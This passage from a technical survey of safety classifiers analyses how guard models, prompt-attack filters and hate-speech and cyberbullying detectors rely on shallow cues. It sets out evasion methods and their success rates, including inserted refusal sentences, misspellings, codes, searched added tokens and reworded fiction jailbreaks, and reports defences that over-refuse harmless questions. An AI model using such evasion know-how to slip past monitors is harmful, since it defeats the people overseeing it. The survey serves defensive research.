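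Results on the XSTest benchmark are good evidence against heavy reliance on these keywords. In its harmful prompts, 36% of the words are associated with safety and only 14% with harm, similar to the 33% and 17% for safe prompts in WildGuard's training data. A guard that mostly counted such words would miss these harmful prompts, but WildGuard caught 91.5% of them with a precision of 98.4%. It must have used other cues, though these could include words or phrases missing from the researchers' two lists.

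The researchers tried to subtract the effect of keywords without retraining the guard. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of the meaning but keeps the vocabulary, and deducted part of the shuffled prompt's score from the original score:

corrected score = f(X) − α × λ × f(shuffled X)

The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and λ depends on how many associated words the prompt contains. A prompt that scores 4 in its original order and 3 when shuffled would get a corrected score of 2.5 if α × λ were 0.5. At full strength, the correction for words associated with harm raised WildGuard's average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered its recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. The correction for words associated with safety raised recall to 95.0% but lowered precision to 65.1%.

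The shortcut had evidently been producing correct verdicts as well as wrong ones, and removing it eliminated both. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that suppressing shortcuts isn't enough and that training has to give the guard something better to rely on. An operator can also trade recall for precision just by raising the threshold, so the correction is worthwhile only if it loses less recall for the same gain in precision.

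### Defences against prompt attacks

Prompt attacks are instructions meant to make a language model disregard what its operator or user wants, and they may be hidden in a web page or document that the model reads. Some defences are filters that label each input, and others are chatbots trained further to resist such instructions. Li, Yu and colleagues tested both kinds in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), using only harmless inputs, so every rejection was an error.

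The edit for the filters changed whether prompts contained trigger words that are common in attacks. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each filter rejected. The first column covers 3,978 ordinary prompts, the second 113 prompts with three trigger words each, and the third the same 113 prompts without those words.

| Filter | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Trigger words removed |
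|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The second and third columns give the better comparison for measuring the effect of trigger words, because only those words differ. Removing them cut ProtectAI's rejections by more than half but lowered Lakera Guard's by only about 11 points. Most of Lakera Guard's errors on these prompts must have another cause, possibly topics or phrasing that resemble attacks even without the trigger words. Removing the words made little difference to Deepset's filter, which rejected nearly everything in both sets and two thirds of ordinary prompts. Li and colleagues emphasise the difference between the first two columns, which reaches 49.4 points for Lakera Guard, and describe it as the effect of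 inserting a single trigger word. However, those columns come from different collections, and the prompts in the second contain three trigger words.

The size of the effect therefore varies widely between filters, and Prompt Guard 2 rejected few harmless prompts with or without the words. The same is true of the specially trained chatbots. One of them, a version of Mistral trained with the SecAlign method, refused none of the prompts with trigger words, while the original Mistral refused 2.65%.

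For the chatbots, Li and colleagues found a much larger effect of position. They put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt and recorded how often the model refused each. These are the refusal rates on MMLU, a collection of questions from 57 subjects:

| Model | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
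| Mistral | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

StruQ, like SecAlign, trains a model to follow its intended instruction and ignore any others in the material it is given. Attacks in the training data often come late in the prompt, so a model could use position as a shortcut for spotting them. In prompts with five questions, a version of Mistral trained with StruQ answered later questions less often.

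But position is a less superficial cue here than an alarming word. An injected instruction and a legitimate second question are both extra tasks, but the injected one comes from someone with no authority to set it, and the text may not reveal who wrote it. A chatbot that refuses the second question has learned a rule that is too broad but still related to the attack. An attacker can leave out a trigger word but not the extra task, although they may be able to put it elsewhere.

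The study's third claim, based on a drop in average accuracy on three sets of exam questions, is that these defences do worse on topics missing from their training data. For five of the six models, however, the averages match those from the two-question test, where the models often refused the second question because of its position. The drop may therefore be the position effect counted again rather than a separate effect of topic.

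Li and colleagues suggest training defences on harmless examples that look like attacks. They expect this to reduce the defences' reliance on words and position, but do not say how many real attacks the defences would then miss.

### A sentence of refusal

In most of these experiments, the text is harmless and the cue makes it look harmful. *When Refusal Looks Safe* did the reverse by adding a cue associated with harmlessness to harmful text. Its researchers first counted the replies to harmful prompts in two datasets used to train guard models:

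| Type of reply | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, labelled harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance, labelled harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

WildGuardMix has no refusals labeled harmful, and GR-Train has almost none. A guard that called every refusal harmless and every other reply harmful would be right about 89% of the WildGuardMix replies without considering anything else they say. But a reply can open with a refusal and then give the harmful answer.

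The researchers created such replies by inserting a short refusal into existing harmful ones. They left the original words unchanged, so the harm is certain to remain, which is a major advantage over tests that delete or replace words. They tried three refusals and counted a failure when at least one changed the guard's classification from harmful to harmless. As a control, they did the same with three other sentences, one announcing the requested information, one mentioning safety considerations and one stating an irrelevant fact. The table gives results on WildGuardTest with the added sentence at the start of the reply, as percentages of all 282 harmful replies in the dataset.

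| Guard | Caught before the edit | Lost after a refusal | Lost after a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner, 1B | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner, 8B | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
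| Nemotron Safety Guard, 8B | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, 4B | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Adding a single refusal sentence to harmful replies made WildGuard miss more than half of those it had caught. Control sentences had almost no effect, so neither the extra length nor the interruption can explain the losses. On a second test, Aegis2 Test, WildGuard missed 59.4% of the harmful replies it had caught when the refusal came at the end. Its recall on that test was 84.8% before the edits, and an adversary who could pick the most effective of the three sentences for each reply would reduce it to about 25%.

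For several other guards, the loss from a refusal is best compared with the loss in the control column. The largest versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard lost only about two points more to a refusal than to an unrelated sentence. But the refusal's position also matters. When it came at the end of the reply, the larger Llama Guard 3 lost 23.9% on Aegis2 Test.

Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable. In the three families with two sizes, the smaller version lost 6 to 7.5 points more than the larger one, averaged across both tests and all three positions (start, middle and end). This matters for deployment because small guards are cheap enough to run on every message.

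Apart from the small Llama Guard 3, the guards with the largest gap between refusals and control sentences are WildGuard, trained on WildGuardMix, and the GuardReasoner models, trained on GR-Train. The gap is almost zero for the two Nemotron guards, which were trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it. Aegis2's developers had added 5,200 artificial safe replies, many of which explain a danger or offer a different kind of help instead of just refusing. These gave the guards more examples of harmless replies that aren't plain refusals, which makes refusal wording less useful as a sign of safety, but they didn't fill the empty cell because they are all harmless.

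The pattern fits the idea that the training data caused the shortcut, but the guards also differ in their underlying models and training methods. Training one model twice, with and without the missing kind of reply, would be a stronger test.

Five of the guards also output a separate label for whether the reply is a refusal. Inserting a refusal sentence often changed the verdict on harm without causing the guard to label the whole reply a refusal. When the sentence changed the larger Qwen3Guard's verdict to harmless, it also changed the refusal label only 18.6% of the time. For the smaller GuardReasoner the figure was 65.5%, the highest of the five.

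An adversary can't add the refusal directly, because the chatbot writes the reply. They would have to get the chatbot to produce a refusal and a harmful answer in the same reply. The experiment inserted refusals into finished replies, so it measures the guards' weakness but not how often a user could exploit it.

### Removing the refusal shortcut

The researchers also tried to remove the shortcut from finished guards. A guard consists of many small components, mainly attention heads, which move information between tokens, and neurons, which process it within each token. The method searches for a small group of components that produces the shortcut and can be switched off without much other damage. It divides the components into a set to keep and a set to remove, and looks for the division that minimises

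L = 10 × L_correct(kept) + L_shortcut(removed) + 10 × L_size

The first term is small when the kept components reproduce the guard's correct verdicts. The second is small when the components marked for removal, used in place of the kept ones, reproduce the mistaken verdicts. The third penalises removing many components. For most guards, the search needed only 300 examples of the shortcut and 150 ordinary replies. The method then permanently sets the removed components to zero, so the repaired guard takes no more compute to run.

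The researchers repaired seven guards, leaving out the two Nemotron guards because they had little to repair. When the refusal came at the start of the reply, the average loss on WildGuardTest fell from 16.39% to 3.44%, and WildGuard's own loss fell from 37.7% to 2.9%. The search had used only refusals at the start, but the average loss also fell for refusals in the middle (from 7.7% to 2.3%) and at the end (from 12.2% to 2.8%). On BeaverTails, a dataset not used in the repair, the average loss fell from 17% to 4%. The guards still recognised genuine refusals almost as well as before, which suggests that the shortcut depends partly on components that this task does not use.

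Average F1 on unedited replies hardly changed, from 75.3% to 75.0%, but some guards got worse in ways the average doesn't show. The smaller Llama Guard 3 went from catching 64% of harmful replies to 77%, but its F1 fell slightly, which implies that its precision dropped from about 70% to 56%. Some of its improvement therefore came from flagging more replies, harmful or not, which makes a "harmful" verdict harder to overturn.

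Removing too many components can badly weaken a guard model's ordinary performance. When the search could remove only neurons, adding a refusal to the start of a harmful reply no longer made WildGuard miss it, but recall on unedited replies fell from 67% to 30%. When the search could remove only attention heads, WildGuard kept its ordinary performance, but adding a refusal still made it miss 16%. Removing both neurons and heads gave the best balance between resisting the added refusal and keeping ordinary performance.

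The tests of the repaired guards used the same three refusals as the search. Three other wordings had also fooled the original guards, in some cases more often than the first three did, so a differently worded refusal might still fool the repaired guards.

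## What happens when the text is deliberately rewritten

Researchers made the edits described so far to find out which cues a detector uses. An adversary edits a message to get it past the detector, but the intended reader must still be able to understand it. In studies of adversarial text, researchers imitate this by altering harmful text that a detector catches and counting how much of it the detector then misses.

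### What changes and what the reader must recover

| Level | What the writer changes | What the reader must recover |
|---|---|---|
| Character | The spelling, or letters for symbols that look similar | Which word the writer meant |
| Word boundary | The spaces | Where each word starts and ends |
| Word | Single words, for synonyms | The original sense from a less usual word |
| Sentence | The whole message, which becomes indirect or part of a story | What the writer is really asking for |
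| Added text | Nothing in the message itself, which gains harmless words | Which part is the message |
| Code | The writing system | The code, then the message |

A detector that works with whole words usually has a fixed vocabulary and treats everything outside it as the same unknown word, so misspelling a word removes the evidence it provided. Detectors that use short runs of characters can still match most of a misspelled word. Synonyms and indirect phrasing are harder to handle, because detecting harm in them requires some modelling of meaning. Added text introduces signs of harmlessness that count against the signs of harm, like the good words that spammers used.

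### From Perspective to HateCheck

Google and Jigsaw built Perspective to score how toxic a comment is. Soon after its launch, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, tested it on nine insulting phrases from its demonstration website. The phrases originally scored between 79% and 91%. Small changes to the spelling or punctuation of the insulting words lowered the scores to between 2% and 20%. Negating the phrases removed the insults, but the scores stayed between 65% and 84%. Perspective evidently relied on recognising particular words, regardless of their context.

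Nine phrases are too few to show how often such changes work. Perspective was fairly robust to random misspellings, so the researchers had to try several changes and watch the score. But a change that worked on a word in one phrase tended to work on the same word in other phrases.

In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) automated the changes and applied them to the test data of seven hate-speech detectors. They also retrained the detectors on a mix of original and altered posts. The table gives F1 on hateful posts for two detectors, one that uses sequences of characters and one that uses whole words.

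| Change | Characters | Characters, retrained | Words | Words, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | | 0.70 | |
| Misspellings | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Digits for letters | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Spaces added | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Spaces removed | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Common words added | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Removing the spaces turns a whole post into one unknown word, which leaves a word-based detector with no evidence. Retraining hardly helps, because the detector would recognize that word only if exactly the same post appeared again. The character-based detector was much more robust to changes in spelling and spacing, but adding words still reduced its F1 by a third.

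By the time Gröndahl and colleagues tested Perspective, an update had improved it. With the changes Hosseini and colleagues had used, the nine phrases now scored between 38% and 94% for toxicity. Gröndahl and colleagues brought all nine below 40% with a new combination of changing the spacing and adding one friendly word. Perspective called comments below that level unlikely to be toxic.

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests detectors for weaknesses in general, not only for evasion. Its 3,728 short test cases fall into 29 functional tests, each covering one kind of hateful statement or harmless statement that resembles hate. Perspective classified between 68% and 89% of the cases correctly in the five tests of altered spelling and spacing. It got only 4% right when a sentence negated a hateful statement, and 16% and 18% in the two tests of counter speech, where someone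 quotes or mentions hate to condemn it. Two detectors built on BERT also failed most of these harmless cases and did worse than Perspective on the spelling and spacing tests, with between 38% and 70% correct. A fourth detector, SiftNinja, did well on most harmless cases, but only because it flagged almost nothing, catching 9% of the hateful cases.

Errors on negation and counter speech are false alarms rather than evasion, but they show that a detector can improve at reading odd spelling without improving at judging what a sentence means. Llama-3 showed the same imbalance when tested in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025). It misjudged 6% of hateful statements written with digits in place of letters, but 94% of statements that quoted hate to condemn it.

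Newer models have largely closed this gap in English. Wang and Song (2026) tested four current language models on HateCheck in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* and found balanced accuracies from 95.3% to 96.6%. Counter speech makes up 27% of the harmless cases, so a model that misjudged half of it could score at most 93.3%. Some of the improvement may come from models having already seen the test cases, which have been public for years. One model missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, often explaining them as personal dislike. Nine of its 32 misses about women involved altered spelling.

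Progress is slower elsewhere. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a similar set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, finds that models still mishandle negation and counter speech, and that fine-tuning only partly helps. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services. All five missed too much implicit hate, which uses indirect or coded language, and flagged too much counter speech.

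Perspective was one of the five. *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) had already found shortcomings in it after a major update in 2022, and *Not-in-Perspective* (Alexiou and Mertoguno, 2026) reports that it still misjudges negated insults. It is unlikely to improve further, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.

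### Guard models under rewriting

In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) tested 13 guard models and the general-purpose model Mistral, which they ran with two different prompts. They altered 100 plainly unsafe requests and, as a control, 100 safe ones. The table shows the share of unsafe requests that three of the guards missed.

| Change | Llama Guard 3, 8B | Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | ShieldGemma, 9B |
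|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 28% |
| Misspelled keywords | 20% | 5% | 48% |
| Disguised keywords | 32% | 4% | 64% |
| Indirect phrasing | 32% | 6% | 49% |
| Code | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One added token, found by search | 54% | 13% | 61% |
| Four added tokens, found by search | 100% | 98% | 97% |

For misspellings, disguised keywords and codes, these figures assume the adversary picks the most effective variant for each request. With a single kind of misspelling, Llama Guard 3 missed between 6% and 13% of requests, so the choice of five kinds accounts for much of its 20% miss rate. The test used only 100 requests, which gives that 20% a margin of error of about eight points either way.

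Granite Guardian looks by far the most robust of the three, but it also flagged many safe requests once they were rewritten. It wrongly flagged 1% of them in their original form, between 10% and 27% with misspellings, and 92% with one kind of disguised keyword. Bassani and Sanchez conclude that the Granite models have learned to treat disguised keywords as unsafe whatever the request. This shortcut happens to work against this kind of evasion. The result for indirect phrasing is better evidence of understanding, because the spelling there is normal. But the researchers had no indirect versions of the safe requests, so the guard may just be flagging vague wording.

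Another experiment used a published jailbreak that wraps a request in layers of fiction. Granite Guardian 3.1 missed only 2% of unsafe requests wrapped this way, but in three of the five fictional scenes it also flagged at least 99% of the safe ones. It was apparently reacting to the story rather than the request. The researchers then reworded the jailbreak while keeping its logic. Granite's miss rate rose from 2% to 52% and Llama Guard 3's from 15% to 68%, and 14 of the 15 models did worse. One would expect this if the guards had learned the wording of known jailbreaks.

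The study measures only whether the guards flag a request. Bassani and Sanchez point out that getting past a guard doesn't guarantee a harmful answer, because the chatbot may still refuse or misunderstand the request.

### Swapped words in cyberbullying

Chats between people have received less attention. Juarez, Abdukhamidov and colleagues knew of only one earlier attack on cyberbullying detectors when they wrote *Analyzing Adversarial Strategies and Countermeasures for Cyberbullying Detection*. They took posts and comment threads from Instagram, Twitter and Vine and used a program to search for synonyms or look-alike characters that would change a detector's classification.

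Replacing words with synonyms changed the verdict of a GRU, a type of neural network, in 87% to 88% of attempts, depending on the platform. It changed the verdict of CyberBERT, a fine-tuned version of BERT, in only 10% to 15%. Swapping in look-alike characters was less effective, succeeding in at most 49% of attempts against any detector.

CyberBERT's apparent resistance may come partly from its input limit of 30 tokens. The Instagram threads average about 590 words, so changes to most parts of a thread can't affect its classification. Tweets average only 13 words, so the 15% on Twitter is more informative. The study also leaves one detector out of the look-alike results because every altered word became unknown to it. Gröndahl and colleagues counted the same effect as a success for the adversary, and it eliminated most of their word-based detector's F1.

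A changed verdict doesn't always mean successful evasion. In one of the study's own examples, the program replaces a vulgar insult with a mild adjective. The detector stops flagging the post, which is hardly insulting any more. The program could also try to get harmless posts flagged, so the success rates may include false alarms as well as evasions.

Juarez and colleagues say that training on altered examples can improve robustness, but they give no figures for how much accuracy it restored. Their discussion of defences mostly explains why attacks fail, for instance because a word has no suitable synonym or a substitute doesn't fit the context.

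### What the defences cost

Text normalisation tries to undo the changes before the detector scores the text, for example by correcting the spelling. In Gröndahl and colleagues' tests, a spell-checker raised the word-based detector's F1 on misspelled posts from 0.40 to 0.67, close to its original 0.70. It helped another detector much less, raising its F1 from 0.23 to 0.43, against an original 0.69. For the character-based detectors, the researchers removed all spaces from the training and test posts. Changes in spacing then had no effect, and F1 on ordinary posts fell by at most 0.03.

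Hosseini and colleagues warn that a spell-checker may cause more false alarms, presumably because it can turn a name or a slang word into an insult. Spell-checking also doesn't help with synonyms or indirect phrasing, which contain no misspellings.

Alexiou and Mertoguno propose a similar step for negation. Their program splits a comment into parts and has the detector score each one. If a negated part scores above 0.5, the program subtracts that score from 1, so 0.93 becomes 0.07. This reduces false alarms on negated insults, but it could also let real insults through, because the method ignores sarcasm and a sarcastic denial can be an insult.

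Training on altered examples restored most of the lost F1 in the table above, except for the word-based detector on posts without spaces. This test favoured the detectors, because the same program produced the altered posts for training and testing. Hosseini and colleagues doubt that developers can include every variant of every word in the training data. Retraining also made one of the seven detectors worse on hateful posts with harmless words added at the end, lowering its F1 from 0.45 to 0.30.

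If developers alter only the harmful training examples, odd spelling becomes a new shallow cue, and the detector may learn to flag anyone who types badly. Granite Guardian's false alarms fit that pattern, although its behaviour doesn't show what was in its training data. Gröndahl and colleagues altered posts with both labels, so an odd spelling did not predict hate.

An ensemble combines the classifications of several models, so an adversary has to fool most of them with the same message. An ensemble helps only if its models have different weaknesses. The character-based and word-based detectors in the table partly meet this condition, because added spaces defeated one and did not affect the other, but added words hurt both.

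Juarez and colleagues tested two ensembles of decision trees. Replacing words with synonyms evaded random forests, which take a vote among 1,000 trees, in only 1% to 4% of attempts on Instagram, but in 25% to 34% on Twitter. It evaded XGBoost, where each tree corrects the errors of earlier ones, in 19% to 45% of attempts on Instagram and 11% to 61% on Twitter. The random forests' resistance on Instagram came with poor recall. They caught only 36% to 55% of the bullying in its original form, so much of it would have escaped detection without any rewriting.

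Large language models handle altered text better than smaller models do. However, Kath and colleagues note that platforms typically use large models only when a smaller model is uncertain, so they never check a rewritten message that the smaller model confidently classifies as harmless.

### What a formal guarantee covers

Tests can show only that a detector withstands the changes that were tried. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) attempt a proof that covers untested changes. They trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each turns a text into a vector x of d numbers, and a final layer computes the score σ(w·x + b) from x. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

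The researchers ran 10,000 toxic statements through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting vectors. Within the box, each number xᵢ lies between a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ. The score rises with w·x + b, so the lowest score in the box is at the corner where every term is smallest:

lowest value of w·x + b = min(w₁l₁, w₁u₁) + … + min(w_d l_d, w_d u_d) + b

If the score at the lowest-scoring corner is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. Suppose each vector has two numbers, the weights are 2 and −1, and b is 0. If x₁ lies between 1 and 3 and x₂ between 0 and 1, the lowest value of 2x₁ − x₂ is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, which gives a score of 0.73, so the proof succeeds for a threshold of 0.5. If one more toxic statement stretches the box down to x₁ = 0, the lowest value is −1, the score is 0.27, and the proof fails.

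The proof failed for all three classifiers, whether the researchers used one large box or several small ones. Each classifier had already given some of the toxic statements a score of 0.07 or lower, and a box can't pass if it contains a statement the classifier misses. The result is therefore less of a discovery than the researchers suggest when they describe it as mathematical evidence of safety holes.

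The second method replaces the box with a smooth probability distribution fitted to the same vectors, and calculates how much of that distribution lies above the threshold. The share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its share to 100% but reduced its precision in an ordinary test from 93% to 63%. A higher guarantee also doesn't necessarily mean a better detector, since GPT-2 outranked Llama on this measure despite an AUROC of only 0.82, compared with Llama's 0.99.

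Both methods cover only the final layer. They don't limit where the earlier layers put a rewritten statement, so a misspelling could move a toxic statement out of the region. The regions also miss many ordinary toxic statements. A single box for Llama, built from 9,900 toxic statements, contained only 23% of the 100 that the researchers had held back. The proofs concern toxicity, so they don't apply to grooming or requests for weapons. A guarantee against rewriting would have to show that every version a reader could still understand stays inside a region that the classifier flags. Kezins and colleagues say defining such a set of texts is still an open problem.

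### From the laboratory to a real conversation

Some studies show much better than others that altered text keeps its meaning. Röttger and colleagues had five people label each HateCheck case, and for 99.4% of cases at least four agreed with the intended label. The researchers then removed the doubtful cases and others built from the same templates. Bassani and Sanchez wrote their indirect requests by hand, because automatic methods often changed the meaning. Gröndahl and colleagues cite earlier research on reading to argue that people can understand their misspellings and digits. The evidence is weakest for the synonym attack on cyberbullying detection, because some of the successful rewrites remove the insult.

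Many attacks also depend on seeing the detector's scores. Hosseini and colleagues could watch Perspective's percentage change after every edit. The attack on the GRU needed an average of 55 queries for a tweet and 2,568 for an Instagram thread. A platform user may learn only that a message didn't arrive, and repeated failures could draw attention to the account. Hosseini and colleagues suggest temporarily blocking users whose messages repeatedly fail.

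Hiding the scores isn't a complete defence, however. Gröndahl and colleagues' changes required no access to the detectors, although one version required knowing which words were common in the harmless training data. Anyone can also download an open guard model and practise on a private copy. Llama Guard 3 8B alone had more than 1.2 million downloads by February 2025. The search for added tokens needs such a copy because it uses the guard's internal calculations.

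The effect of rewriting depends most on who is meant to read the text. A chatbot can often decode text that its guard can't. When requests were written in one of the codes that Bassani and Sanchez tested, none of the 15 guard models flagged unsafe requests more often than safe ones. An operator could block all text that the guard can't read, but this would inconvenience some harmless users. The operator could also check the chatbot's reply, which may be in plain language.

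Most children couldn't decode a message like that, but light misspellings and slang are common in ordinary chats and probably cause them little trouble. None of these studies tested altered messages on children, so they don't show how far an adult could disguise a message before a child stopped understanding it.

A search of arXiv, a large archive of research papers, found no study that attacked a grooming detector by rewriting the messages, though one may exist elsewhere. The cyberbullying study is the nearest substitute, and it suggests that detectors based on word counts, which are common in grooming research, could be easy to evade. But rewriting might not always help the offender. The classifier that Parapar and colleagues trained treated some misspellings as signs of a predator, so altered spelling could have raised an offender's score.

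Offenders may also be more persistent than people who post insults. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) argues that they will put significant effort into making an account's activity and connections look normal. That argument is about behaviour, but an offender willing to do that would probably also take care over wording. The request to the child is still a conserved feature, but an offender can reword it so that the child still recognises it and a detector limited to its usual forms does not.

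## How detectors handle harm spread over a long conversation

An adult may groom a child over weeks of chat, and a chatbot user may split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. A session-level detector scores the conversation so far instead of each message alone, so it can use evidence that builds up over many messages. But it can also learn to rely on shallow cues that a single message doesn't have, such as the conversation's length, the order of its parts and its changes of topic.

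### Warning while a grooming chat is still going on

Most grooming detectors classify a finished chat or a piece of one. Vogt and colleagues built a detector that checks a chat after every new message. A fine-tuned BERT model labels a window of the latest 50 messages as grooming or harmless. The detector raises a warning once a set number of the last ten windows are labeled grooming.

Suppose the model gives the first ten windows these verdicts, with 1 for grooming and 0 for harmless:

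| Window | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grooming verdicts so far | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The detector issues a warning at the sixth window when the warning level is 3, and at the ninth when it is 5. The window moves forward one message at a time, so the higher level delays the warning by three messages. In the researchers' tests, higher levels improved precision but lowered recall and delayed warnings.

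The rule protects against isolated errors, but errors will often come in runs. Neighbouring windows share 49 of their 50 messages, so one harmless message that misleads the model can affect up to 50 verdicts in a row. Vogt and colleagues suspect that differences between training and use also cause runs of wrong verdicts. For example, they trained the model on segments that begin after a long pause and therefore often open with a greeting, while the windows can begin anywhere.

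The detector never makes a final decision that a chat is safe. Some early text classification methods stop checking once the text looks safe, and Vogt and colleagues point out that an offender could evade them by starting with a long stretch of harmless messages.

To compare detectors, the researchers penalise late warnings. A warning after message l has a penalty of

penalty(l) = −1 + 2 / (1 + e^(−p(l − 1)))

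The penalty is 0 for a warning at the first message and approaches 1 as the warning gets later. The constant p sets how fast it rises. By convention, p is set so that the penalty reaches 0.5 at the median chat length, here 1,055 messages. The researchers thought this far too late and chose message 90 instead, which makes p about 0.0123. A warning at message 18 then has a penalty of 0.10, and one at message 200 has a penalty of 0.84. A detector's speed is 1 minus its median penalty, and its final score is F1 multiplied by speed.

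| Model | F1 | Median warning | Speed | F1 × speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.89 | message 18 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| BERT-large | 0.88 | message 54 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| MobileBERT | 0.80 | message 44 | 0.72 | 0.58 |

BERT-large came second partly because one of its three training runs went badly. Any early warning in a grooming chat raises the final score, even if signs of a decoy prompted the warning.

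### What labels for individual turns add

*Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (An, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) counts a warning as correct only if it comes at a risky turn. The study uses the ChatCoder2 chats in which each message is labeled by phase. Messages that groom the victim or try to arrange contact count as risky, but small talk and exchanges of personal information do not.

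SCoRL, a method for detecting grooming in chats, first fine-tunes RoBERTa to judge whether the current message is risky, given up to 50 earlier ones. It then uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards, to teach the model when to raise an alarm. The model is rewarded for an alarm at a risky turn and penalised for one at any other turn, and both amounts are larger for earlier alarms. It also gains a point for reaching the end of a harmless chat without raising an alarm, and loses a point for doing so in a grooming chat.

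The table shows results for 69 grooming chats and 11,733 harmless ones. Precision by chat is the share of alarms raised in grooming chats, and precision by turn is the share raised at a risky turn. Every detector raised an alarm in at least 98% of the grooming chats.

| Detector | Precision by chat | Precision by turn | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogt and colleagues' method, BERT-base | 21.5% | 4.7% | 0.69 |
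| RoBERTa, one label for the whole chat | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.94 |
| RoBERTa, a label for each turn | 63.3% | 20.2% | 0.63 |
| SCoRL | 54.8% | 47.5% | 0.57 |

Vogt and colleagues' method had a precision of 82% in their own test. Its precision was lower in this test because only 0.6% of the chats are grooming, compared with 11% of the segments in theirs. The method did not become less accurate. Its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 2.1% of the harmless chats in this test and about 2.6% of the harmless segments in theirs.

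The two RoBERTa rows are the best evidence for labeling each turn separately, because they differ only in their labels. The model flagged more than half of the harmless chats when it was trained with every message in a grooming chat labeled "risky", but about 0.3% of them when each turn had its own label.

Turn labels also make it harder for a model to rely on the source of a chat. If every message in a sting chat has the same label, a model can do well by recognising the decoy. If the chat contains both risky and harmless messages, the decoy's presence doesn't help to tell them apart. The model then has to find another rule, which could still be shallow, such as relying on sexual vocabulary. An and colleagues describe harmless sexual chats that SCoRL correctly did not flag, but they give no error rate for such chats.

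Reinforcement learning mainly changed when the detector raised the alarm. Judging from the figures, RoBERTa with turn labels appears to have raised it at a risky turn in about a third of the grooming chats, compared with 85.5% for SCoRL. But SCoRL also raised more false alarms in harmless chats and gave its warnings later. It is the better detector only if an alarm at a harmless-looking turn is a mistake, which is not always the case. A detector that judges 50 messages together may respond to a risky message but reach its warning level a few turns later, when the conversation has moved on to a harmless topic such as school.

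High recall on this test is weak evidence that a detector recognises grooming, because the grooming chats are much longer than the harmless ones. They average 2,050 turns, while the harmless ones average 36 because the researchers treated short segments as complete chats. A detector that raised an alarm at random, with a probability of 0.2% at each turn, would catch 98% of grooming chats of average length and wrongly flag only 7% of the harmless ones. It would score poorly on speed, though, since its alarms would typically come after more than 300 turns.

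### Risk that no single turn reveals

For chatbots, Mishra and colleagues give a formal definition of what they call conversational risk accumulation. A session consists of turns t₁ to tₙ, each a user's message and the reply. Let y be 1 if the session as a whole violates the policy. A function g scores each turn alone, and a function G scores it in the light of the turns before it. Risk has accumulated if

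y = 1

max g(tᵢ) < τ

max G(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) ≥ θ

where τ is the threshold for turns and θ the threshold for sessions. If both are 0.5, a harmful session qualifies when its three turns score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 alone but 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 with the history.

The definition depends on the monitor, so the same session would no longer qualify if a better turn-level monitor scored the third turn 0.6. The third condition requires only that some suitable G exists, so a function that always returns 1 would meet it. The condition is meaningful only if G also keeps harmless sessions below the threshold.

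The researchers' detector tracks three signals:

- Drift is the distance between the topic at the start and the topic now. The detector represents both as vectors and subtracts their cosine similarity from 1, which gives 0 when the vectors point the same way.
- Accumulation measures how much the chatbot has disclosed about each person, organisation or place. Sensitive details and nearly complete profiles count for more.
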